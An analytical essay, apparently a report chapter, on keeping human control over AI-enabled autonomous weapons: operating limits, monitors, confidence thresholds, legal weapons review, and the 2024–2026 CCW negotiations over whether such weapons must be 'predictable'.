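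Wood (2026) defends this approach in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, even for weapons that nobody can supervise after launch. He compares them to a smart thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. The owner may not understand every adjustment but still controls the temperature by choosing the setting. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He argues that human control depends on the policy loop. His argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the weapon's program, so he excludes weapons that learn in the field.

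### Area, time, number and type

In 2020 the ICRC and SIPRI recommended combining several kinds of control. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, explains in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that these include human supervision, a way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on its targets and on where and when it operates.

Physical limits are the most dependable because they hold even if all the software fails. Wood points out that a weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

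Limits in software are more flexible. Each time the model proposes a strike, a short program compares the munition's position with a boundary, the time with a deadline, and the number of strikes so far with a maximum. Engineers can read this program and test it separately from the model. But it depends on accurate inputs. If jamming can put the munition's estimate of its position off by 500 metres, engineers can draw the boundary 500 metres inside the area the commander has checked. A square of 10 km by 10 km then shrinks to 9 km by 9 km, reducing the search area by 19%.

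The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures. Operating limits mainly reduce the consequences. For example, a munition limited to one strike can hit only one wrong target, even if its targeting model is wrong every time. But the limit has to cover all the munitions together. If an army launches 40 munitions that can each strike once, they could still destroy all 40 trucks in an aid convoy. To cap the total at three strikes, the army must either link the munitions or launch only three.

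Limits on target type are weaker because they depend on the weapon's ability to recognise the target. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, so he would keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The restriction to tanks works only because of these limits on place and time. A learned model has the same problem, since an order to strike only military trucks does not protect a school bus that the model labels as a military truck.

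Designers can avoid some of this by letting the model block an attack but not start one. The radar-hunting munition would then dive only if it detected a matching radio signal and the camera software did not block the dive. The commander could be sure that it would never dive on anything the simple version would ignore. However, it could no longer recognise a radar whose crew had changed the signal.

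Even a veto can change which target the munition strikes. The simple version dives on the first radar it finds, which may be in an empty field. If the camera software mistakes a scarecrow in that field for a person, the adaptive version flies on and may dive on a second radar beside a family that the software fails to detect. The veto can still reduce harm on average, but it does not make every flight safer.

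### When a monitor takes over

Engineers can add a second program that monitors the model for signs that it is operating outside the conditions they tested. For example, the picture may be darker than any in the tests, or the label for one vehicle may keep changing. If a reading falls outside the tested range, the monitor overrides the model and switches the weapon to a simpler mode.

A self-driving car can pull over, but it is less obvious what a munition should do. If it went back to using only the radio signal, it would stop checking for people just when the camera was unreliable. A safer mode would prevent any strike and make the munition either search elsewhere or end its flight over an area the commander chose beforehand. If a ship's gun held fire during a missile attack, however, the crew could die.

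Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose that 50 scenes in 1,000 are unlike anything in the tests, and that the monitor detects 90% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the familiar scenes. It will switch modes correctly 45 times and needlessly about 48 times, and it will miss 5 unfamiliar scenes. Because about half the switches are needless, an army may be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

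### Holding fire when the score is low

A designer can also prevent the weapon from striking an object unless the model's confidence score for that object's classification is above a threshold.

The following figures are illustrative. On the busy coast with 5 enemy radars and 500 similar civilian objects, only 32% of the recogniser's flags were correct. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.2%, but also cuts detection from 95% to 70%. The share of correct flags is then

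(0.70 × 5) / (0.70 × 5 + 0.002 × 500) = 3.5 / 4.5 ≈ 78%

| Threshold and conditions | Radars flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, 5 radars | 4.75 | 10 | 32% |
| Stricter threshold, 5 radars | 3.5 | 1 | 78% |
| Stricter threshold, 1 radar left | 0.7 | 1 | 41% |
| Stricter threshold, 5 radars, unfamiliar conditions | 2 | 15 | 12% |

The stricter threshold prevents nine of the ten wrong flags, but the recogniser then misses an average of 1.5 radars instead of 0.25, and those radars may guide missiles at the army's own aircraft. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that armies acting in good faith will accept more missed targets to avoid wrong ones, and bases this on the Protocol's presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. But an army about to send bombers past those radars has a strong reason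 to lower the threshold.

Even with the stricter threshold, more than one flag in five is wrong, and the share rises to over half if the enemy switches off all but one of its radars. In the last row, the threshold is unchanged, but detection has fallen to 40% and the false-positive rate has risen to 3%, so a given score no longer indicates the same likelihood of a target as it did in the tests.

### Why a confident score can be wrong

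Many recognisers turn raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If the model gives class i a raw score of zᵢ, its reported confidence in that class is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The percentages always add up to 100 across the classes that the engineers listed. If the only classes are "military truck" and "civilian truck", the model splits the total between them even when the camera is pointing at a haystack. If the haystack gets a raw score of 4 for "military truck" and 0 for "civilian truck", the model reports a military truck with 98% confidence. This means only that the haystack resembles a military truck more than a civilian one in the features the model uses, not that it is probably a truck.

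Engineers can check whether a model is well calibrated, which means that about 95% of the objects with a score of 95% belong to the class reported. The result depends on the test images. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of splitting one dataset at random into a training part and a test part. The test images then resemble the training images, so a model can be well calibrated on them and still give high scores to wrong classifications after a distribution shift.

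*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a model trained to identify targets in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Like Shaya's network in new scenes, such a model can quickly lose accuracy because of changes that a person would consider irrelevant, and people may not notice the failure.

A score can also mislead in familiar conditions if military objects are rarer than they were in the tests. Suppose that half the test objects were military, as were 19 out of every 20 objects that scored 95%. A score of 95% then multiplies the odds that an object is military by 19. On the busy coast, those odds start at 5 to 500, so the score raises them to 95 to 500, which is about a 16% chance that the object is an enemy radar. On the quiet coast, where the odds start at 5 to 20, the same score means an 83% chance.

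### Approval and recall

A person looking at the picture might easily recognise the haystack, given a radio link and enough time. A 2026 opinion piece on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act and must answer for an AI system's target recommendations without being able to fully audit them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Defina argues that autonomous systems may need to operate at human speed for people to keep control, which would remove part of the reason for using them.

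*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a human operator and an AI system assessing proportionality together. Their proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the mission. The rest of the time, the simulation's rules required a delay, a new plan or an end to the mission. The modellers chose the inputs, including the quality of the AI's explanations, so the figure is not evidence of how real staff would perform. But it illustrates that a meaningful check may often delay or stop a mission, which gives a commander in a hurry a reason to weaken the check.

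Recall also depends on communications. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the 2012 version of the American directive lists degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. Engineers therefore have to choose what the munition does when it loses its link. If it continues until somebody recalls it, an enemy can prevent the recall by jamming the link. Engineers could instead let it strike only while it receives a confirmation every 30 seconds, so that jamming makes it hold its fire. This is safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy protect its radars by jamming the munition.

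### Do explanation tools help a commander?

Software that explains a model's output might help people decide whether to approve a strike. A common kind produces a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Wood retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a system's heatmap for labelling a picture of a dog "Siberian husky" looked much like its heatmap for labelling the same picture "transverse flute". The heatmaps showed which parts of the picture mattered, but not why they supported either label.

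Wood argues that explanations are useful to people who design weapons and fix their faults, but much less useful to those who use the weapons in combat. With an unsupervised weapon, nobody can read an explanation during the flight, and a list of everything that might affect its behaviour would be too long to use beforehand. With a supervised weapon, a short explanation may leave out what matters, while a full one takes too long to read. Explanations could even encourage armies to put people in charge of systems they barely know. He would rather operators train with a particular system until they can predict what it will do, and compares this to working with animals in combat.

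Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, takes the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He argues that commanders cannot easily verify a target if they do not know what information the system used and how it weighted that information. He also thinks the duty of constant care requires them to understand the basis for a recommendation. A commander who relies on an unexplained assessment of proportionality may lose control over that assessment without knowing it.

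Sullivan's and Wood's arguments are strongest for different systems. One of Sullivan's examples is the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets to people. Israeli officials credited it with raising the number of possible targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. People can use explanations from such a system if they have time. An officer who reviewed 100 targets in a ten-hour shift would have six minutes for each, so Sullivan's argument is also a reason to recommend fewer targets. Wood is right that an explanation during the flight helps no one when nobody can contact the munition.

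But Wood underestimates how useful the designers' findings can be to a commander. Shaya's recogniser, for example, relied on the ground around vehicles. An engineer who discovers this kind of reliance could tell commanders not to use the recogniser on kinds of ground it wasn't tested on. A commander can follow that instruction without reading a heatmap or understanding the network.

### The law in one half, learning in the other

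In 2022, Kwik and colleagues made their proportionality formula part of a larger design. In this design, engineers write the legal tests as explicit rules so that people can check why an attack passed or failed them. Learned models may supply the information the tests need.

| Step | Learned or written? | Who or what supplies the content? |
|---|---|---|
| List the possible attacks | May be learned | Intelligence about the situation |
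| Predict the results of each attack and their probabilities | May be learned | Data and models |
| Score each result for military advantage and effects on civilians | Learned | People who label examples with numbers |
| Combine the scores with the probabilities | Written | The two previous steps |
| Remove attacks that break weapons treaties | Written | The treaties |
| Remove attacks that fall short of the mission's goals | Written | The commander, who sets minimum scores |
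| Compare harm with advantage, and select less harmful options | Written | The scores, and the proportionality threshold p |
| Rank the attacks that pass every test | Written | The scores for military advantage |

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) extend the earlier design with a part that removes unlawful targets, and assume that this part works. If no attack passes every test, the weapon has no lawful option that meets the commander's goals. The design lets the weapon repeat the process when circumstances change.

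Neither version specifies who should set p, which determines how much harm is excessive. The scores are a bigger problem, because the people who label the training examples might score the destruction of a radar months before the battle, without knowing whether the enemy will have one radar or twenty. Schmitt and Thurnher would have a commander judge the value of a type of target at launch. In this design, people who have never heard of the operation could make much of that judgement earlier.

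Zurek and colleagues call the scoring "the key technical and moral challenge". A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), includes an experimental verification of the system. But verifying that the system calculates correctly from the scores does not establish that the scores are right.

Mistakes are easier to find in a written test than in a trained network, and the 2023 version appears to contain one. Its score for civilians is higher when an attack does less harm. As printed, an attack passes the proportionality test if its military advantage is no greater than p times this score. Suppose that p is 1 and that two attacks both score 60 for civilians. An attack with an advantage of 50 passes, while one with an advantage of 90 fails, although the second achieves more and does no more harm. This reverses the legal test, presumably by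 accident, and a reader can find the mistake by working through the formula. If a network had learned the same error, engineers might need many trials to notice it.

Zurek and colleagues suggest that a commander could carry out the other tests and leave only the minimisation of harm to a drone. This is the design's most convincing use. The commander decides that the radar is worth attacking and how much harm would be excessive, and the software checks whether waiting 30 seconds would let a cyclist pass.

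### What a legal review approves

Legal reviewers should examine the limits on a weapon's adaptation long before any commander relies on them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". According to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), a thorough review considers whether any rule bans or restricts the weapon, then whether its normal or expected use complies with IHL.

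A review therefore covers a weapon together with its intended use. Kwik and colleagues give the example of the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli cities during the Gulf War. Many condemned those attacks, but the same missile might pass a review if its designers intended it only for places without civilians. Similarly, reviewers might approve a recogniser with many false positives for use under water but not on a busy road.

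The United States reviews its weapons although it is not a party to the Protocol. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the rigorous hardware and software tests that autonomous weapons must also go through before the armed forces receive them. If a weapon fails its legal review, the reviewer can list changes that would allow it to pass later, such as a shorter search, a smaller warhead or a stricter threshold. These limits would then be part of what the reviewer approved, and a commander who removed them would be using a weapon that nobody had reviewed in that form.

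As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, the review must come before a state uses a new weapon. It is difficult to decide when a changed weapon counts as new. Repainting a munition clearly makes no legal difference, but new model weights can change which objects it strikes, even if it looks the same and has the same name. If an update could change the answers that the first review relied on, there is a strong case for repeating at least the affected parts.

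If every version needed 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claimed failure rate below 0.1%, weekly updates would require 156,000 trials a year. A design in which the model can only block attacks could reduce this work, because an update could not add to the objects that trigger the munition. Reviewers would not have to reconsider the radio trigger after each update, but if the original approval depended on the camera software's ability to detect people, they would still have to check that this ability had not declined.

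Learning in the field is harder to review, because the weapon may change after every flight or even during one. Wood cites McFarland and Assaad, who conclude that such learning calls for a much stricter review but does not automatically make a weapon unlawful. A cautious army could use the weapon to collect data in the field but retrain the model only at its base, then test and review each new version before deploying it. The weapon would adapt more slowly, but commanders would know which version they had.

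Armies may be under pressure to do less testing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the US defense secretary to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the secretary must also review the directive every year, but this doesn't mean reviewing every weapon. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the secretary a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

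### Sixty people beside the road

The column of 600 refugees, about a kilometre long, shows what these limits can achieve. The munition's explosion endangers anyone within 50 metres, so a strike on a radar right beside the road would endanger up to 100 metres of the column, or about 60 people. A smaller warhead that endangers people within 10 metres would reduce that number to about 12.

The commander can therefore know the worst case in advance, even though the weapon contains an unexplained neural network. The munition will strike at most once, inside the search area and before the deadline, and will endanger no more than 12 people in a column like this one. But these limits do not determine whether 12 deaths would be excessive, because that depends on which radar the munition finds.

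The limits can replace a judgement at the time of the strike only if the worst harm they allow would be acceptable even for the least valuable target the munition might strike. They may meet this condition over open sea or an empty plain, but they do not meet it beside a road, because one possible target there is a spare radar that the enemy hardly needs. Wood would answer that the commander should set narrower limits or not launch. Defina goes further and argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use.

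The camera makes the worst case less likely but does not remove it. If the software detects the refugees 90% of the time, the expected number of people in danger from a single pass falls from 12 to 1.2. That helps only a commander who plans for the average rather than the worst case. Either way, whether the strike is excessive depends on how much the radar matters that afternoon, and limits on area, time and explosive power do not reflect that.

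## What have states agreed to require?

States negotiating in Geneva have also tried to restrain autonomous weapons by limiting the area, time and number of strikes. The CCW has 128 parties, and since 2024 its Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The elements could be used in a treaty but are not binding. The Group works by consensus, so one delegation can block wording that all the others accept. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after two years of argument over whether the elements should require an autonomous weapon to be predictable.

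### From "predictable" to "anticipated" and back

A draft of August 2024 already said that the effects of these weapons "must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", and *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) describes the objections. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty, and her account is openly partisan, but it sets out the objections clearly. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph, arguing that the four terms are not legal categories. The United States argued that existing IHL does not require them, that they lack consensus, and that they would be out of place in a legal instrument.

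By 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which the Group had provisionally agreed, no longer contained any of the four terms. It addressed foresight in two other provisions. One banned the use of LAWS if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The other called on states to ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon could "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

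The ban is close to Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, but "anticipated" is new and makes explicit a duty of foresight that the Protocol only implies. Because the ban joins the two words with "and", limits alone are not enough. A commander who had limited a munition to one strike would still have to anticipate the effects of that strike. The draft leaves it to IHL to determine how well, but IHL contains no figure. Two states could therefore agree to the ban and still disagree about the same weapon, if one accepts a reliable error rate as sufficient foresight and the other wants the commander to assess every possible strike.

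Under the December text, states were also to ensure that a system could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A munition that extended its own search area in flight would clearly fail this test. The test is harder to apply to a munition whose learning changes how it recognizes military trucks. Its parameters might still be to attack military trucks in a given area before four o'clock, although it would now strike different objects.

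On 7 July 2026 the Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft report that restored the four terms. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 kept the ban, and paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the weapon's operation and functioning. Paragraph 32 is about foreseeable effects, while 39(c) is mostly about predictable behaviour. The simple radar-hunting munition would do well under 39(c) because it dives on every matching signal, but its commander could still breach paragraph 32 by releasing it over an area about which little is known. The version with a camera might do better under paragraph 32 than under 39(c).

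| Text | Provision | Subject | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of August 2024 | Paragraph 6 | Effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | "Adequately" |
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraph 2 | No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | "As required by IHL" |
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraph 7B | Users can anticipate and control effects | "Adequately" |
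| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 32 | No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | "As required by IHL" |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 39(c) | Functioning predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | "Adequately", for predictable and reliable |
| Chair's suggestions, 11 August 2026 | Paragraph 40(c) | The same four terms | None |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Paragraph 39(c) | Reliable, predictable and traceable | "Adequately", for reliable only |

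### The September debate

The Group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a set of transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. They are not official records and contain obvious errors, such as "loss" for LAWS, so they are a better guide to what delegations wanted than to their exact words.

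Delegations began with the suggestions that the Chair had circulated in August. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. It also wanted tests to reflect how unpredictable real combat is. Peru asked the Chair to keep the requirements on all four terms. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of such weapons than almost any other state, supported predictability and reliability. Its delegate said that any responsible user must want a weapon to have both, so the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense".

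That helps show that predictability is not only a humanitarian concern, but it covers only part of the problem. An army may be satisfied with a munition that predictably destroys the enemy's radar regardless of who is nearby.

Other delegations would accept the terms if the Chair restored a qualifier, and France and Australia asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia said a system had to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within IHL. Singapore supported both countries, noting that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard of predictability the paragraph required.

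The United Kingdom also asked for "sufficiently" before "predictable". Its delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. She added that in AI, "traceable" means that investigators can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output. It does not generally mean that they can trace a weapon back to an accountable person. The United Kingdom thought traceability in this technical sense was so close to explainability that it suggested keeping only "explainable".

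The Chair did nearly the opposite in his revised draft of 3 September, which kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged when introducing it that some delegations did not think the terms were agreed under IHL or had a shared interpretation, but said that the paragraph was very important to many others. He had also changed the paragraph's opening so that states would ensure that people could understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, rather than that they did, because understanding is difficult to ensure. This change is bigger than it looks, because if the engineers know that a recogniser often misses people on carts, that limitation "can be understood" even if the commander has never heard of it.

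According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the United States preferred to delete 39(c), although it was willing to work on the concepts. It also wanted paragraphs 39 to 41 to make clear that the purpose of these measures was compliance with IHL. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what precise standards the terms set or how they related to IHL. Turkey had a narrower objection to the wording, in which "adequately" had been restored before "reliable" but "predictable" was unqualified later in the sentence. Its delegate said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. Read literally, the sentence could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including a human operator.

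Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier. But it wanted to keep the word, because people cannot anticipate a weapon's effects unless its behaviour is predictable. It also did not see how accountability could work without traceability. Switzerland asked how an attacker could comply with IHL, for example when estimating collateral damage, without being able to predict what the weapon would do.

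The Swiss question and the Israeli objection are both sound, and they are compatible. The law presupposes prediction, but the word "predictable" does not specify how much. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly, and predictability as "reliably anticipating" its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. These definitions separate two ideas that delegations often treated as one, but they do not set how reliably people must anticipate an output, and they do not cover conditions that nobody foresaw.

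### What "adequately" does

Without a qualifier, "predictable" looks like a rule under which any unpredictable weapon fails. No weapon could pass if that rule were applied strictly, which is why even the word's supporters were willing to qualify it. "Adequately predictable" is a standard, like "drive with reasonable care", because someone has to judge how much predictability is enough for a particular weapon at a particular place and time.

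States could have written a fixed rule by choosing a number, such as a ban on any weapon that misidentifies more than 1% of civilian vehicles in tests. That rule would allow a weapon with an error rate of exactly 1% on a main road used by 3,000 civilian vehicles a day, where it would misidentify about 30 of them daily. It would ban a weapon with an error rate of 2% even on a desert track used by 10 civilian vehicles a day, where it would misidentify about one every five days. Like the limit of three civilians within 20 metres, the rule leaves out facts that matter. States would also have had to agree on the tests, because a recogniser like Shaya's can do well in familiar scenes and badly in new ones.

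The people drafting the law therefore face much the same choice as the engineers, and a standard is probably better for them. The Australian version gives that standard some content by tying adequacy to a purpose. If a commander needs to know whether the munition might dive beside a busy road, information that doesn't help answer that question is inadequate, however high the average score.

The drawback is that, before an attack, the army that wants to use the weapon will usually be the one applying the standard. The December text provided for internal investigations and for states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, but it did not create an outside body to check whether a state's interpretation of "adequately" was reasonable. Two armies could read the same test report, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have met the requirement.

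Delegations argued over other small words for similar reasons. The revised draft had added "as feasible" to a paragraph on the factors that people should consider when exercising judgement and control. Sri Lanka objected that this could turn "an imperative legal duty into a discretionary operational preference". The United Kingdom and Switzerland worried that the same phrase weakened the paragraphs on bias, while Norway could not see what it added there, since those paragraphs used only "should". The United States then suggested having no qualifier in the paragraphs on bias, and the Chair removed the phrase from them.

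Norway's point also applies to predictability. Paragraph 39 used "should" too, so even an unqualified "predictable" would have been a recommendation. Paragraph 32 used the stronger phrase "it is prohibited" to ban effects that an attacker cannot anticipate and limit. Russia wanted to replace that phrase with "must not be used", and described the change as stylistic. India sympathised. Norway thought the two phrases meant more or less the same, but wanted to keep "prohibited" because many states favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

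### The report of 4 September

The Group was still working on the text on its last evening. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the result as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Drafts are a poor guide to its contents. In the version of 3 September, the elements ran to paragraph 47, and legal reviews were in paragraph 38. Turkey, commenting on the final text the next day, placed legal reviews in paragraph 37 and the recommendations, which follow the elements, in paragraph 46, so at least two paragraphs had been removed or merged with others. Delegations had also left paragraph 39(c) unresolved at the last public reading, and the United States had announced significant changes to paragraph 32. Any agreed requirement of predictability is therefore best cited from the adopted report.

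In den Bosch described the outcome a week later to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties would decide what to do next. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. He says they also contain measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability, though the elements may still include them.

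Austria told the same committee that the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. One known deletion was a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The Chair had removed it on 3 September. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Without that paragraph, the draft banned the use of certain weapons but not their manufacture.

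The December text used the phrase "human judgement and control". *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgement", and the speaker from Nottingham University noticed that "human" no longer came before "control". Readers can still take both words to refer to people, since the December text and later drafts accept that machines cannot bear responsibility. But a state could now argue more easily that software may supply some of the control.

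In one of two statements put on the record before the adoption, the Chair explained which weapons the elements cover, according to the United Nations transcript. Coverage depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. A weapon counts as a LAWS if personnel give it a class of targets and it determines which objects to engage, but not if they have themselves identified a particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation. The radar-hunting munition is clearly covered, because its commander approves only a type of signal.

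Turkey then said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that each "must" reflects only the obligations a given state already has. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control. Turkey also took the provision on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

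The other parties did not adopt Turkey's reading, but it is hard to dismiss because the Group had agreed to formulate elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. On this reading, even a clear requirement of predictability in the report would add nothing to the existing IHL obligations of Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

### What the United States asks of its own weapons

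American policy has stricter requirements for predictability than the request to delete 39(c) might suggest. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, stop or seek further input from an operator. If the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

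The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, including that systems should be "reliable" and "traceable". The United States therefore asks its engineers to build in qualities it did not want in paragraph 39(c). An engineer can work towards traceability before anyone has settled what would count as a breach of it, but a lawyer advising on an international obligation needs to know, so the two positions are less inconsistent than they sound. The American delegation said its main concern with the September draft was whether it stated the law correctly.

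But the directive also contains a standard, "appropriate" human judgement, which varies with the weapon and the mission, much like "adequate" predictability. American officials decide what is appropriate, and they can also rewrite the directive. The presidential memorandum's 90-day period for updating it ended on 3 September, the day the American delegation asked to delete 39(c). The 2023 wording may not last, and other states have no say in what replaces it.

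### A mandate to "develop" an instrument

The Review Conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the parties gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

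The conference chose the verb "develop" as a compromise after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak, reported that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

Russia had explained its position to the preparatory committee in September. It accepts that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that people must control them, but it sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own methods of control. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. That argument is worth considering, but it does not mean that each state should decide for itself how much testing the claim needs.

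The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It repeated its call for bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people. It had supported the July draft as a strong enough basis for negotiations, but had also asked for rules that go beyond existing IHL. One of these would restrict use to military objectives by nature. The July draft had no restriction of this kind, and the December text had a looser one, which restricted use to "military objects".

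Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. At the start of the March session, Varella counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiating based on the Group's text, and more than 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that 66 of them were parties to the CCW, slightly more than half of its 128 parties. That might have been enough if the CCW made decisions by majority.

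The UN General Assembly does decide by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to the ICRC statement that Anews quotes. Such resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate. About 70 states back the Geneva text, far fewer than 163, which suggests that it is easier to vote for a treaty in general than to commit to particular wording.

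Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Austria warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not solve the outstanding issues. Russia considers any other forum counterproductive, and the United Kingdom and China also want the work to continue within the CCW. Staying would keep the work in a forum that includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, whose armed forces are among those a treaty would most need to bind. But in that forum, any of them can refuse consent to a definition of "adequately predictable" that would rule out a weapon it wants to use.
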